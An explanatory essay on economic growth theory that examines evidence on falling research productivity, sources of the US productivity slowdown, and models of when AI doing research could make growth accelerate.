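For the whole economy, it matters much less whether we measure the gain per researcher in percentage or absolute terms. At 1.5 percent a year, TFP rises about 2.8-fold in 70 years, so a 41-fold fall in the percentage gain per researcher is still a 14-fold fall in the absolute gain.

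A post on the Progress Forum, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, adds that people also get better at finding ideas. If difficulty were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries still to make. Better research tools don't change the estimates of β, though, because measured research productivity already includes any gain from tools such as computers, and it still fell.

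### Could research be spread over more products?

The rival theory of the late 1990s, in which a larger population makes a greater variety of products, explains the economy-wide figures without assuming that ideas have become harder to find. Suppose the number of researchers doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while the number of products doubles from 100 to 200. Each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 1 percent a year. Research productivity, measured as growth divided by the total number of researchers, would appear to have halved, although each team achieved as much as before.

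Bloom and colleagues chose their cases mainly to test this theory, which predicts that progress on a single product can stay steady without more research. Research on chips grew 18-fold and research on corn seed 23-fold, with no lasting gain in the rate of progress. Chip research rose eightfold even under the narrowest definition, which counts only the part of each firm's research that its patents tie to semiconductors. This weakens one possible defense of the theory, that "chips" are now many products, from phone processors to memory.

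Some versions of the theory treat each firm as a separate product, so perhaps more firms make chips and each does no more research than before. The data on listed companies count against this, because research within the typical firm also grew quickly. But those data are the weakest of the set, so this part of the test is less convincing than the part based on chips.

The theory could also be true in a more extreme form, in which existing products barely improve and growth comes from new ones, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. In that case, economy-wide data are a direct test of it, because the number of products is the stock of ideas. Under the theory, a constant number of researchers should have kept growth steady, and 23 times as many should have produced far faster growth.

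One remaining possibility is that the extra researchers all went into improving existing products, where returns diminish, while a constant number kept inventing new products as successfully as ever. Bloom and colleagues thought this unlikely, and it is hard to see why companies would keep adding people to the less rewarding kind of research for 70 years.

### The burden of knowledge

If research productivity has fallen, one reason may be that the easiest discoveries came first. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of semi-endogenous growth theory) offered another in a 2009 article, *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man*. He argued that researchers have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. According to Bloom and colleagues, he found that inventors' age at first patent and the size of their teams had both risen over time.

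The extra years of study can explain only a little of the decline. If a researcher starts inventing at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65, a career shrinks from 40 years to 35, a loss of one eighth. Specialisation could reduce output per researcher much more. When one person can no longer master everything an invention requires, several people have to share the work, and if an invention needs four specialists instead of one inventor, output per person falls by three quarters. Even then, most of a 41-fold fall would remain unexplained.

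The evidence for this theory is also indirect. Fort and colleagues point out that Benjamin Jones connected older inventors and larger teams to economic growth only through a model. He did not show in the data that growth suffered as inventors got older.

### Patents per research dollar have not fallen

In most of their cases, Bloom and colleagues judged research by changes in productivity, yields or sales. An idea that nobody adopted would not show up in those figures, so the researchers behind it would seem to have achieved nothing. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of a new, higher-yielding seed that farmers do not buy because they have never heard of it or because switching is risky.

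Fort and colleagues therefore asked separately whether research still produces ideas, measured by patents, and whether ideas still make firms grow. They used confidential Census Bureau records on almost all private US firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Many earlier studies covered only listed companies or manufacturers, whose importance has shrunk. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent by the 2010s.

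After inflation, research spending almost tripled over the period, but patents rose faster. By the mid-2010s firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per research dollar as in the late 1970s. The ratio fell among listed companies, which may be why earlier researchers thought research was becoming less productive. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices rather than graduate pay. Skilled pay has risen faster than prices, so measured research effort grows faster on their method than on Bloom's. If anything, their result therefore understates the rise in patents relative to research effort.

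They also found that when a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent in the late 1970s, it tended to get about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it tended to get about 4.6 percent more for the same increase.

The second step also shows no sign of weakening. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's stock of patents went with an extra 1.2 points of growth in its sales per worker between 1977 and 1982, and an extra 3.7 points between 2012 and 2017. These are correlations, and a firm with a popular product may both patent more and sell more.

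Growth that firms' own patents could not account for did weaken. Adjusted for patents, size and age, growth in sales per worker rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its starting level. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because the largest ones have become better at keeping rivals out. A simpler possible explanation, they note, is that US sales figures may miss part of what firms' research earns, because many firms now design their products in the United States but make them abroad.

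Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. It cites work by Decker and others, also based on Census records, in which the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before but less productive firms gained market share. A good idea raises national productivity only a little if the firm that has it cannot expand.

### Do patents measure ideas?

A patent is a legal right, and firms' reasons for seeking one can change even if their research does not. Firms keep some inventions as trade secrets and protect others with several overlapping patents to keep competitors away. If firms became keener to patent, patents per research dollar would rise without any increase in ideas.

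Fort and colleagues addressed this concern with two other measures. The first was how often other firms' patents cited a patent within five years. The second was a count of "breakthroughs", patents whose wording resembles later patents but not earlier ones. Citations per research dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell back, but ended above where they had started. They add that the link between patents and firms' growth should have weakened if patents had become less valuable, but it did not.

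That reply is good but incomplete, because a patent can help its owner without helping the economy. If a phone maker patents a feature that wins customers from a rival, its sales rise, but total output may hardly change. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention that established firms may be shifting towards "defensive" research that protects their position. Such research could produce many patents and a strong link between patents and sales while adding little to national productivity.

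One of Fort's results also points the other way. The team estimated in 18 ways whether firms were getting fewer patents than their research and other characteristics would predict. Only two of the estimates showed a clear long-term decline, but one of them was the most direct comparison, between patents granted and research spending.

More basically, counting patents does not settle whether percentage growth is getting harder. Suppose researchers add 10,000 patents a year to a stock of 1 million, and the same number of researchers later add 15,000 a year to a stock of 2 million. Patents per researcher have risen by half, as in Fort and colleagues' data, but the growth of the stock has slowed from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. A rise in patents per researcher rules out a β above 1 for patents but is compatible with any value between zero and 1, and semi-endogenous growth theory requires only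 a β above zero.

The same applies to the link between patents and sales, because Fort and colleagues measured the percentage growth of each firm's patents, so going from 10 patents to 20 counts the same as going from 100 to 200. The link can therefore stay just as strong while each patent matters less.

Fort and colleagues estimate that patents accounted for 1, 4, 2, 1, 4, 3, 2 and 2 percentage points of the growth in patenting firms' sales in the eight five-year periods from 1977 to 2017. Research spending almost tripled over those years, but their contribution shows no upward trend. Fort and colleagues suggest that the effect of research may be too erratic to show up in a few decades, or may reach other firms in ways their method cannot trace. The lack of a trend is also what one would expect if each percentage point of growth took more and more research to achieve.

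Their data begin in 1977, but by Bloom and colleagues' figures, most of the fall in research productivity since the 1930s had happened by the 1980s. Both accounts could be right about different decades, if ideas became much harder to find before 1980 and poor diffusion has contributed more to the slowdown since then.

Weak markets are a poor explanation for chips, where progress is measured by the number of transistors, not sales. Chip density rose on schedule for more than 40 years, yet it took 18 times as many researchers to keep it rising. Weak markets are a more plausible explanation for crop yields and national productivity, which depend on what farmers and firms choose to adopt.

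On balance, the evidence that each researcher adds a smaller percentage to productivity than in the 1930s is strong, and Fort's results do not overturn it. They do make it less certain that the difficulty of finding ideas fully explains the decline, especially since 1980. If some of the decline happened after the ideas were found, an estimate of β near 3 for the whole economy is probably too high. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Fort's co-author Nathan Goldschlag works, argues that adding many AI researchers makes most sense if low output per researcher is the main constraint. Finding more ideas would help less if good ones are already going unused.

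## How much of the productivity slowdown comes from slower growth in research?

Research effort in rich countries has kept rising since 2003, but more slowly than before. How much this slowdown hurt productivity depends on how much growth came from research beforehand and how quickly growth responds when research effort changes.

### Where 2 percent a year came from

US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950. Jones's 2021 paper divides this growth among its sources. Part of it comes from capital, education and the share of people with jobs, and the rest is TFP growth. The theory of ideas then divides TFP growth further:

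TFP growth = gain from better allocation + γ × growth of research intensity + γ × growth of the labour force

The last two terms come from the long-run result that the stock of ideas moves with research effort raised to the power γ. Research effort is the labour force multiplied by research intensity, the share of workers who do research, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. (TFP here is in labour-augmenting units.)

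| Source of growth | Points per year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0 | Measured; the ratio has hardly moved |
| Education | 0.5 | Measured schooling, times an estimated return |
| Share of people with jobs | 0.2 | Measured; up from about 55 to 62 percent |
| TFP | 1.3 | What remains of the 2 percent |
| – better allocation | 0.3 | A rough figure from research on discrimination |
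| – population growth | 0.3 | Assumed γ of 1/3, times assumed labour force growth of 1 percent |
| – research intensity | 0.7 | What remains of the 1.3 |

The education figure is fairly reliable. Average schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade over the twentieth century, and an extra year typically raises a worker's pay by 5 to 7 percent. This implies growth of about 5 percent per decade, or half a percentage point a year.

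The figure for allocation is much less certain. Allocation means who does which job and which firms get the workers and machines. If hospitals stop turning away talented women, the country gets better doctors without anyone having a new idea. Jones reports that Hsieh and colleagues estimated in 2019 that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. But Bils and colleagues found that allocation within US manufacturing got worse, though they thought at least two thirds of the change might be measurement error. Jones chose 0.3 and called the number very uncertain.

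That leaves 1 point a year for ideas. This figure alone cannot determine both γ and the growth of research intensity, so Jones sets γ at one third and labour force growth at 1 percent a year. Population growth then contributes 0.33 points, and research intensity must account for the other 0.67, which requires it to have grown by 2 percent a year. That 2 percent is inferred from these figures rather than measured.

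It is also lower than the official counts of researchers imply. Two decades earlier, Jones (2002) had used those counts to make a more careful estimate in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*. He assumed that only five countries were pushing the frontier forward: the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Their combined number of researchers grew by 4.8 percent a year from 1950 to 1993, while their total employment grew by 1.2 percent. Research intensity therefore rose by 3.6 percent a year, more than quadrupling over the period. Fernald and Jones (2014) extended the estimate to 2007 in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*.

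| | Jones 2002 | Fernald and Jones | Jones 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1950–1993 | 1950–2007 | Since about 1950 |
| What grew by 2 percent a year | Output per hour | Output per hour | Output per person |
| Capital relative to output | 0.1 | about 0 | 0 |
| Education and skills | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Share of people with jobs | – | – | 0.2 |
| Better allocation | – | – | 0.3 |
| Research intensity | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
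| Population growth | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| γ | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Growth of research effort (% a year) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 (implied) |

Most of the disagreement comes from how the estimates classify the sources of growth. The first two columns cover output per hour, so they exclude a rise in the number of people with jobs. They also have no separate entry for allocation, so its 0.3 points are counted under ideas. Fernald and Jones give education a smaller role because they use an index of workforce quality instead of years of schooling. Another version of *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* says that this index, not the longer period, explains why its results differ from those of 2002.

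The value of γ could be much lower than any of these. If productivity growth had shown no trend between 1950 and 1993, γ would be productivity growth divided by the growth of research effort, 1.46/4.83, or 0.30. But productivity growth fell during those years while research kept expanding, which suggests that research had less effect than that. Jones's 2002 statistical estimates ranged from about 0.05 to 0.33. If γ was 0.05, population accounted for only 0.06 of the 2 points.

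An older method, which treats research as an investment and multiplies the amount invested by its rate of return, offers an outside check. US research spending of 2 to 2.5 percent of output, with a return to society of 20 to 50 percent, adds between 0.4 and 1.25 points to annual growth. In labour-augmenting units that becomes 0.6 to 1.9 points, which includes the 1.3 to 1.5 points that Jones attributed to ideas in 2002. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used the same method in 1989 and got only about 0.2 points, mainly because it left out federally funded research and assumed that knowledge loses almost 9 percent of its value every year. Jones's number is therefore plausible, but towards the top of the range.

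### A long-run cause that has done little so far

In all three accounts, population growth accounts for about a fifth of economic growth or less. In the same theory, however, it is the only source of economic growth in the long run, because the other sources eventually reach limits while population can keep growing indefinitely.

Time in school cannot exceed a lifetime, the share of people with jobs cannot exceed 100 percent, and allocation cannot improve once every worker is in the best possible job. Each of these sources of growth therefore has only a level effect.

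Research intensity also has a ceiling, because the share of workers who do research cannot exceed 100 percent. In 1993 a little over 0.75 percent of American workers were researchers by the official definition. Raising that share to 100 percent would increase research intensity 133-fold. With γ at one third, income would eventually rise about fivefold, ignoring the fact that nobody would be left to produce anything. Population growth of 1 percent a year would produce the same gain after about 490 years and would keep raising income after that, but its effect over five decades would be small.

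The limited sources of growth all rose together in the postwar period. Jones calculated that if research intensity had stopped rising in 1950, productivity fifty years later would have been 17 to 32 percent below its trend, with γ at 0.20. The size of the gap depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work.

This may also explain an older puzzle, why American incomes have grown at a nearly constant 2 percent a year since 1870. Jones argues that the economy had not settled into its long-run path, although economists usually read steady growth as a sign that it has. If schooling and research intensity each rise at a steady pace, they add a steady amount to growth, which can then stay constant for decades at a rate well above what the economy could sustain without them. Some evidence suggests that these increases began long before 1950. Engineers had been a growing share of the workforce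 since 1900, and school enrolment rose sharply from about the same time.

The weak point in Jones's argument is that he takes the rise in research intensity as given. Nothing in the model makes it rise at the pace needed to keep growth steady, so the steadiness remains partly a coincidence. A similar rise has also ended before without growth falling. The economic historian Paul David showed that much of American growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising rate of investment in machines and buildings. That rate could not rise for ever either, and when it stopped rising, schooling and research took over.

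Schooling and research intensity, the share of the workforce doing research, both have limits as sources of growth. Schooling is probably close to its limit. Americans born in the 1880s got about 7 years of it and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later cohorts have got no more. About 85 percent of young Americans finish high school and a third graduate from a four-year college, and both shares have been roughly flat since the 1990s. Research intensity is far from its limit, so if it has begun to rise more slowly, a shortage of people is not the reason. By official counts, fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people were researchers when Jones wrote in 2021. If research intensity started at 0.75 percent of the workforce and grew by 2 percent a year, it would take 130 years to reach 10 percent.

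### How slowly growth responds

When research effort starts growing more slowly, productivity growth does not drop at once to its new long-run rate. The idea production function gives the speed. With β measuring how fast ideas get harder to find and λ allowing for duplicated work, as before, it implies that

percentage change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth of R − β × growth of A

The first term is the extra help from new researchers, and the second is the rising difficulty of the work. Suppose that β is 3, λ is 1, ideas are growing by 2 percent a year and research effort is growing by 3 percent, which is enough to sustain idea growth of only 1 percent. Difficulty rises by 6 percent a year, 3 points faster than research effort, so the growth rate of ideas falls by about 3 percent in the first year, from 2 percent to 1.94 percent. That decline is barely noticeable, but such declines accumulate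 over the years.

The time that growth takes to get halfway to its long-run rate is

half-life = 1/(β·g*) × ln((g₀ + g*)/g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start and g* is the long-run rate. With g* at 1 percent, Jones gets the following half-lives.

| β | Starting from 2 percent (years) | Starting from 4 percent (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 203 | 112 |
| 1 | 41 | 22 |
| 3 (whole economy) | 14 | 7 |
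| 5 | 8 | 4 |

When β is 3, growth falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent in about 14 years, and the next quarter-point fall takes another 17. When β is 0.2, the same fall from 2 to 1.5 percent takes two centuries, because ideas get harder to find so gradually that a burst of progress can last for generations. The difference between a level effect and a permanent change in growth would then have little practical importance.

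The table keeps the long-run rate at 1 percent, which simplifies the comparison but is high if population is growing slowly. A lower long-run rate lengthens the wait. In 2002 Jones asked what would happen if research intensity stopped rising and research grew only because the labour force grew by 1 percent a year. Productivity growth would start at 1.46 percent. It would move halfway to its long-run rate in 21 years if γ were 0.33, and in 13 years if γ were 0.20. Those figures assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work. With heavy duplication (λ of one quarter), the waits are four times as long.

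### Testing the dates

With these speeds, we can test whether research growth slowed early enough, and by enough, to cause the two falls in American productivity growth.

Slower growth in research did not cause the 1973 fall in productivity growth. Labour-augmenting TFP growth dropped by 2.4 percentage points, from 3.2 percent a year to 0.8. Over roughly the same time, research growth seems to have slowed only a little. It averaged 4.8 percent a year in Jones's five countries from 1950 to 1993, and 4.1 percent in the OECD countries from 1981 to 2003. The two groups differ, but together the figures suggest growth of around 5 percent before 1981 and around 4 percent afterwards. A slowdown of that size would lower TFP growth by about a fifth in the long run. Even if all of it had happened in 1973, it would have lowered average TFP growth over the next two decades by only about a quarter of a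 percentage point, a tenth of the actual fall.

Even if the number of researchers had stopped growing altogether in 1973, with β at 3, TFP growth would still have averaged about 1.7 percent a year until 1995, twice the actual US rate. The theory predicts a gradual slowdown, which does not fit the abrupt drop in 1973. It also has trouble explaining the recovery after 1995, which would have required a surge in research beforehand.

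The end of the space race cannot explain the sudden drop in productivity growth, even though, as Jones notes, the space programme and the military build-up caused a bulge in American research intensity between 1955 and 1975. Statisticians value the direct output of defence and space work at cost, so by construction that output shows no productivity growth. Only the side benefits for other industries could have raised measured TFP. Those may eventually have been large (the internet began as a defence project), but they took decades to arrive.

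Slower research growth better explains the fall in productivity growth after 2005. On the Bureau's standard measure, TFP growth fell from 1.3 percent a year to 0.6, a loss of 0.7 points. Research growth had slowed by more than a third in the United States and by about a third in the OECD, and Jones points out that long-run growth should eventually slow by the same proportion. A slowdown of a third would take about 0.4 points off TFP growth, which is most of the loss.

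The full effect takes time to appear. The next table applies the idea production function to these figures, assuming that λ is 1, that TFP growth had been at its long-run rate until 2003, and that new ideas raise productivity immediately.

| Researchers counted in | Long-run loss of TFP growth (points) | Average loss expected in 2007–19 (points) | Share of the actual 0.7-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
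| United States | 0.5 | 0.13 | about a fifth |
| OECD countries | 0.4 | 0.13 | about a fifth |
| OECD, China and Russia | 0.1 | 0.02 | a few percent |

In the OECD case the half-life is about 19 years, so TFP growth would not have covered half the distance until 2022. The result does not depend much on β, because β × g* in the half-life formula equals λ times the growth of research effort, which is known. Two of the assumptions could matter more. Research growth may have been slowing since the 1980s, and allowing for that raises the share to nearly a quarter. Delays between a discovery and its use would lower the share. A chart of breakthrough patents in a 2022 Jones lecture carries the remark "Long and variable lags!?"

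Slower growth in research has probably accounted for about a fifth of the productivity slowdown since 2005, and for much less if Chinese research counts fully towards the frontier. Most of its effect would still be to come.

### What else slowed productivity?

Slower growth in research explains a tenth of the first fall in productivity growth and a fifth of the second, so other causes must explain most of both. Those causes must also fit the timing of the falls. Statistics that have always missed some growth, or markets that have always wasted some talent, could explain why growth is low but not why it fell.

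The economist Robert Gordon thinks that great inventions such as electric light, running water and the internal combustion engine transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), he defends an earlier paper in which he argued that innovation was faltering. Fernald and Jones describe the worry that people have already found the easiest and most important ideas.

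Put that way, Gordon and Jones agree, since a β above zero also means that the easier discoveries came first. But β describes a smooth decline, while Gordon's inventions come in bursts, which fit the dates much better. With γ at one third, research effort growing by 5 percent a year supports TFP growth of about 1.7 percent a year. The actual rate in 1948–73 was 3.2 percent, or 1.5 points higher. If the spread of a few great inventions accounted for the difference, it raised productivity by about 45 percent over those 25 years, and its end explains up to 1.5 of the 2.4 points of growth lost after 1973. Computers and the internet could then have caused a second, smaller burst of growth between 1995 and 2007.

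This is the best available explanation of the 1973 slowdown, but explanations like it are easy to produce, because the 1.5 points are whatever research does not explain, and any such remainder can be attributed to a great invention. Fernald and Jones draw several possible shapes for the idea production function, including one with waves of easy and hard discoveries, and note that we cannot tell from past data which shape comes next.

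Another explanation is the shift from goods to services. Dietrich Vollrath, in *Fully Grown* (2020), counts it as one cause of slower growth and a sign of success, since people spend more on services once goods have become cheap. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year in making goods and 1 percent in services, and a tenth of the economy moves from goods to services, overall growth falls by 0.2 percentage points. The shift began well before 1973 and has been gradual, so it explains a long decline better than either sudden fall. It also cannot explain a slowdown within manufacturing, where Goldin, Koutroumpis and Lafond (2020), in *Why is productivity slowing down?*, found the largest part of the slowdown after 2005.

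The final version of that study, *Why Is Productivity Slowing Down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2024), compares the years after 2005 with the decade before in five advanced economies. Growth in output per hour fell by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points a year, depending on the country. The study attributes much of the fall to a combination of measurement errors, less capital per worker, weaker benefits to other firms from investment in things like software and know-how, slower growth of trade, and slower improvement in the allocation of resources. It also discusses whether innovation itself slowed down, but doesn't estimate how much this contributed. The 0.13 points in the table above become 0.2 in labour-augmenting units, the right ones for comparison with output per hour, so other causes could account for most of the fall.

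Measurement error can help explain the slowdown only if it has grown. It is reasonable to suspect that it has, because free maps and video calls make life better without adding much to measured output. But for this to explain all of the 0.7-point fall in American TFP growth, statisticians would have had to miss an extra 9 percent of output by 2019, beyond whatever they already missed in 2007. Although some mismeasurement is likely, an error that big is hard to believe.

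Worse allocation has hurt some countries. In Italy and Spain, TFP fell for two decades even though, as Jones notes, neither country had lost knowledge. For the United States, the evidence is mixed. Hsieh and colleagues credit falling discrimination with 0.3 percentage points of annual growth from 1960 to 2010, and those gains continued through the slump after 1973. If they are now running out, annual growth could fall by up to 0.3 points, but only from about 2010 on.

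Market power is closely related to bad allocation. A firm without serious rivals can charge more and produce less, and it has less reason to improve. American industries have become more concentrated since the 1980s, and many economists find that firms' markups (prices relative to costs) have risen too. But a higher markup has only a level effect, so markups would have to keep rising to keep growth down.

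Two other changes lowered income growth without affecting TFP. The population aged. Schooling also stopped rising, which reduces growth in output per person by up to half a percentage point a year. Fernald (2016), in *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth*, regards education and demographics as the main reasons to expect slow growth in American incomes.

### Fewer people, fewer new firms

Population growth can also affect productivity without changing the number of researchers. A country whose workforce grows quickly needs more workplaces every year, and many of them belong to new firms. When the workforce grows slowly, existing firms can meet most of the extra demand. In the United States, new firms fell from around 12 percent of all firms in the 1980s to around 8 percent in the mid-2000s.

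*Population Growth and Firm Dynamics* (Peters and Walsh, 2021) presents a model in which this matters for growth. New firms either introduce new products or displace an incumbent by making its product more efficiently. In the long run, the number of products has to grow as fast as the population. If the number of products grew more slowly, each product would have more and more customers, and rising profits would attract new firms. If it grew faster, profits would disappear and nobody would start a firm. When the population grows more slowly, new firms therefore introduce fewer products and displace fewer incumbents.

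Peters and Walsh fitted their model to Census records of American firms in 1980 and then fed in the actual and projected growth of the labour force. That growth halved from 2 to 1 percent a year between 1980 and 2015, and is officially projected to fall to 0.24 percent after 2050. The model reproduces nearly the whole decline in the rate of firm entry, though it was fitted only to the 1980 rate. In the model, average firm size eventually rises from 20 employees to 37, and growth in output per person falls from 2.0 to 1.6 percent in the long run, or about 0.2 points for each point of decline in population growth.

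Falling population growth has the opposite effect in the short run. Firms face fewer new competitors and can expect to survive longer, which makes starting one more attractive. People therefore create more products per inhabitant, and the extra variety raises incomes. In the model, this makes growth faster for about two decades after 1980 and slower after that. Falling population growth therefore cannot have caused the slump of 1973–95 in this way, but the timing fits a slowdown after 2000. Average markups rise by only about 1 percent in the model, which gives little support to the idea that demography explains market power. The version that Peters and Walsh published in 2026 reaches the same broad conclusions about new firms, concentration and long-run growth.

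Their 0.2 points should not be added in full to Jones's figure, because both numbers largely reflect fewer people creating fewer new products. Jones's γ implies that growth falls by 0.33 points for every point that population growth falls. Inokuma and Sánchez (2023), in *From Population Growth to TFP Growth*, isolate a more clearly separate effect. In their model, slower population growth leaves an economy with a larger share of old firms, which improve more slowly, and the number of products plays no part. Each one-point fall in population growth lowers productivity growth by 0.13 points in the United States and 0.22 in Japan. They put the loss of American TFP growth from 1970 to 2060 at 0.3 points, and this loss also comes gradually.

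Inokuma and Sánchez also looked for the effect in the 50 American states. Comparing states directly is risky, because workers move to places where productivity is growing. They therefore predicted each state's labour force growth from its birth rate about 20 years earlier, which later productivity cannot have influenced. Each extra percentage point of labour force growth went with 0.11 to 0.16 points of extra growth in output per worker, which is close to the model's figure.

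*Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, a newer paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research summarised in September 2026, finds the opposite. Countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, and American local areas with lower birth rates had faster wage growth. The proposed reason is that a shortage of young workers pushes firms to invent and adopt labour-saving machines. Places with lower birth rates file more patents for labour-saving technology, and countries and industries affected by lower birth rates also have higher TFP growth.

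Ideas spread between places, so comparing places cannot settle whether a shortage of people slows discovery at the frontier. Such comparisons are a much better test of the effect on new firms, which is mostly local, but the two sets of results on that effect conflict. American labour force growth fell by one percentage point between 1980 and 2015. On Inokuma and Sánchez's estimates, the resulting shortage of young firms would lower long-run productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. If labour-saving inventions offset this effect, the loss could be zero.

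## When would AI researchers make growth accelerate again?

A country that doubles its income can double its number of computers within a few years, but not its number of scientists. If computers running AI systems could do research, new ideas would raise output, the extra output would pay for more computers, and those computers would produce more ideas.

This AI research loop would make growth accelerate only if each round gained more than it lost to ideas getting harder to find. The idea production function, which explained the original loop, also shows how strong the new one must be.

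### If machines did all the research

Suppose that computers do all the research while people and machines still make goods together. Output is

Y = A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α)

where A is the stock of ideas, K is capital (every kind of machine, including computers) and L is the number of workers. Here α is capital's share in production, about one third. If a fixed fraction of capital works in research, research effort grows as fast as capital does.

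The loop then has two links, one of which runs from ideas to capital through investment. A 1 percent rise in A raises output by σ percent, and part of the extra output goes into new machines, which raise output again. Capital and output both end up σ/(1−α) percent higher.

The link from capital back to ideas depends on λ, which allows for duplicated research, and on β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by λ/β percent, at which point the greater difficulty has used up the extra effort. Multiplying the two links gives the strength of the whole loop:

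loop strength = λσ / (β(1−α))

If λ/β = 1/3, which matches Jones's estimate of β for the American economy, and if σ = 2/3 and α = 1/3, then the loop strength is 1/3. A 1 percent gain in ideas leads to a further gain of 1/3 percent, which leads to another of 1/9 percent, and so on. The total is 1.5 percent, so the loop makes every gain 50 percent larger.

The same multiplier applies to long-run growth. If population grows at rate n,

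growth of A = (λ/β) · n / (1 − loop strength)

With human researchers and population growth of 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 0.33 percent a year. With machine researchers, ideas and income per person both grow by 0.5 percent a year. Replacing every human researcher with a computer would therefore add only a sixth of a percentage point to long-run growth.

If automation suddenly made research effort ten times as large, income per person would still eventually be about three times as high as without that jump. But this would be a level effect, and growth would settle back to 0.5 percent.

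If the loop strength is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and growth accelerates without limit. At exactly 1, growth is steady in the long run if population is constant, but keeps speeding up if population grows.

### If machines also made the goods

The loop is weak in this example because output depends heavily on human workers, whose number does not respond to output. Automating the production of goods raises α and makes each new idea lead to more capital. The table holds λ/β at 1/3, σ at 2/3 and population growth at 1 percent a year.

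| Capital's share, α | Loop strength | Growth of income per person, human researchers (% a year) | Growth of income per person, AI researchers (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.01 | accelerates without limit |

For growth to accelerate, α has to pass 0.78, the point where 1−α equals λσ/β, or 2/9. Most of the increase in growth before that point comes when α is close to it. Automation that raises α from one third to 0.6 adds less than one percentage point to growth, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 adds five points.

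These figures assume that σ stays at 2/3, which means that new ideas improve the work of machines as well as the work of people. If ideas made only people more productive, σ would equal 1−α and would shrink as machines took over. The loop strength would then stay at λ/β, or one third, unless firms automated all goods production. The threshold of 0.78 is therefore specific to this example, and a different kind of technical progress would move or remove it.

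Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the general condition in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their interpretation, α is the fraction of goods-making tasks that machines do, and research has a similar fraction. If machines do only half of research tasks, the loop strength halves, and α has to reach 0.89 instead of 0.78. Growth can therefore accelerate without limit before machines do everything, as long as their output can make up for a shortage of human work and no human tasks are weak links.

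The 2019 proof contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) gives a shorter proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote in response to Jones's prompts. The proof shows that, with constant population, capital and ideas become infinite at a finite date when the loop strength is above 1. In one example, where machines do half the tasks in both goods production and research, growth explodes if σ is above 1/2. But the example sets β at only 1/2, and with β at 3, σ would have to be above 3.

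In the Malthusian world, growth accelerated if γ, which is λσ/β, was larger than the exponent on land. Here it accelerates if γ is larger than 1−α, the exponent on human labour. The two conditions have the same form because a growing stock of machines cannot make more workers, just as a growing population could not make more land. Labour's share is about two thirds, twice the share that Kremer gave to land, so the threshold for γ is now about twice as high. Automating goods production lowers this threshold by reducing labour's share.

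### Better software on the same chips

So far we have assumed that a computer does a fixed amount of research, so the only way to get more research is to buy more computers. But AI developers also improve software, so that the same chips can do more. This makes a much faster feedback loop possible, because AI systems can use better software almost as soon as somebody writes it, without waiting for a factory to make more chips.

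Let A now stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. If C is the stock of chips, research effort is C·A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth of A = (C·A)^λ · A^(−β) = C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, growth speeds up as software improves if λ/β is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Here λ and β are the values for research on AI software, which may differ from those for the whole economy, where the ratio is 1/3.

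Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive this condition for two kinds of progress. If software takes less computing power to run, the same chips can run more AI researchers. If it takes less computing power to train, developers can train a more capable system with the same chips. The condition is then the same if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the training gain, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. They define an intelligence explosion as a burst of progress in which AI research achieves years of advances in months or less.

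Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. His baseline estimate is that AI software gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could run 23 times as many AI researchers after about three and a half years. Research effort in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

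### Is the ratio above 1?

When software quality and research effort both grow steadily, λ/β is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and growth in research staff at 0.86, both continuously compounded, which gives a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort would then make software about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress going at the same pace.

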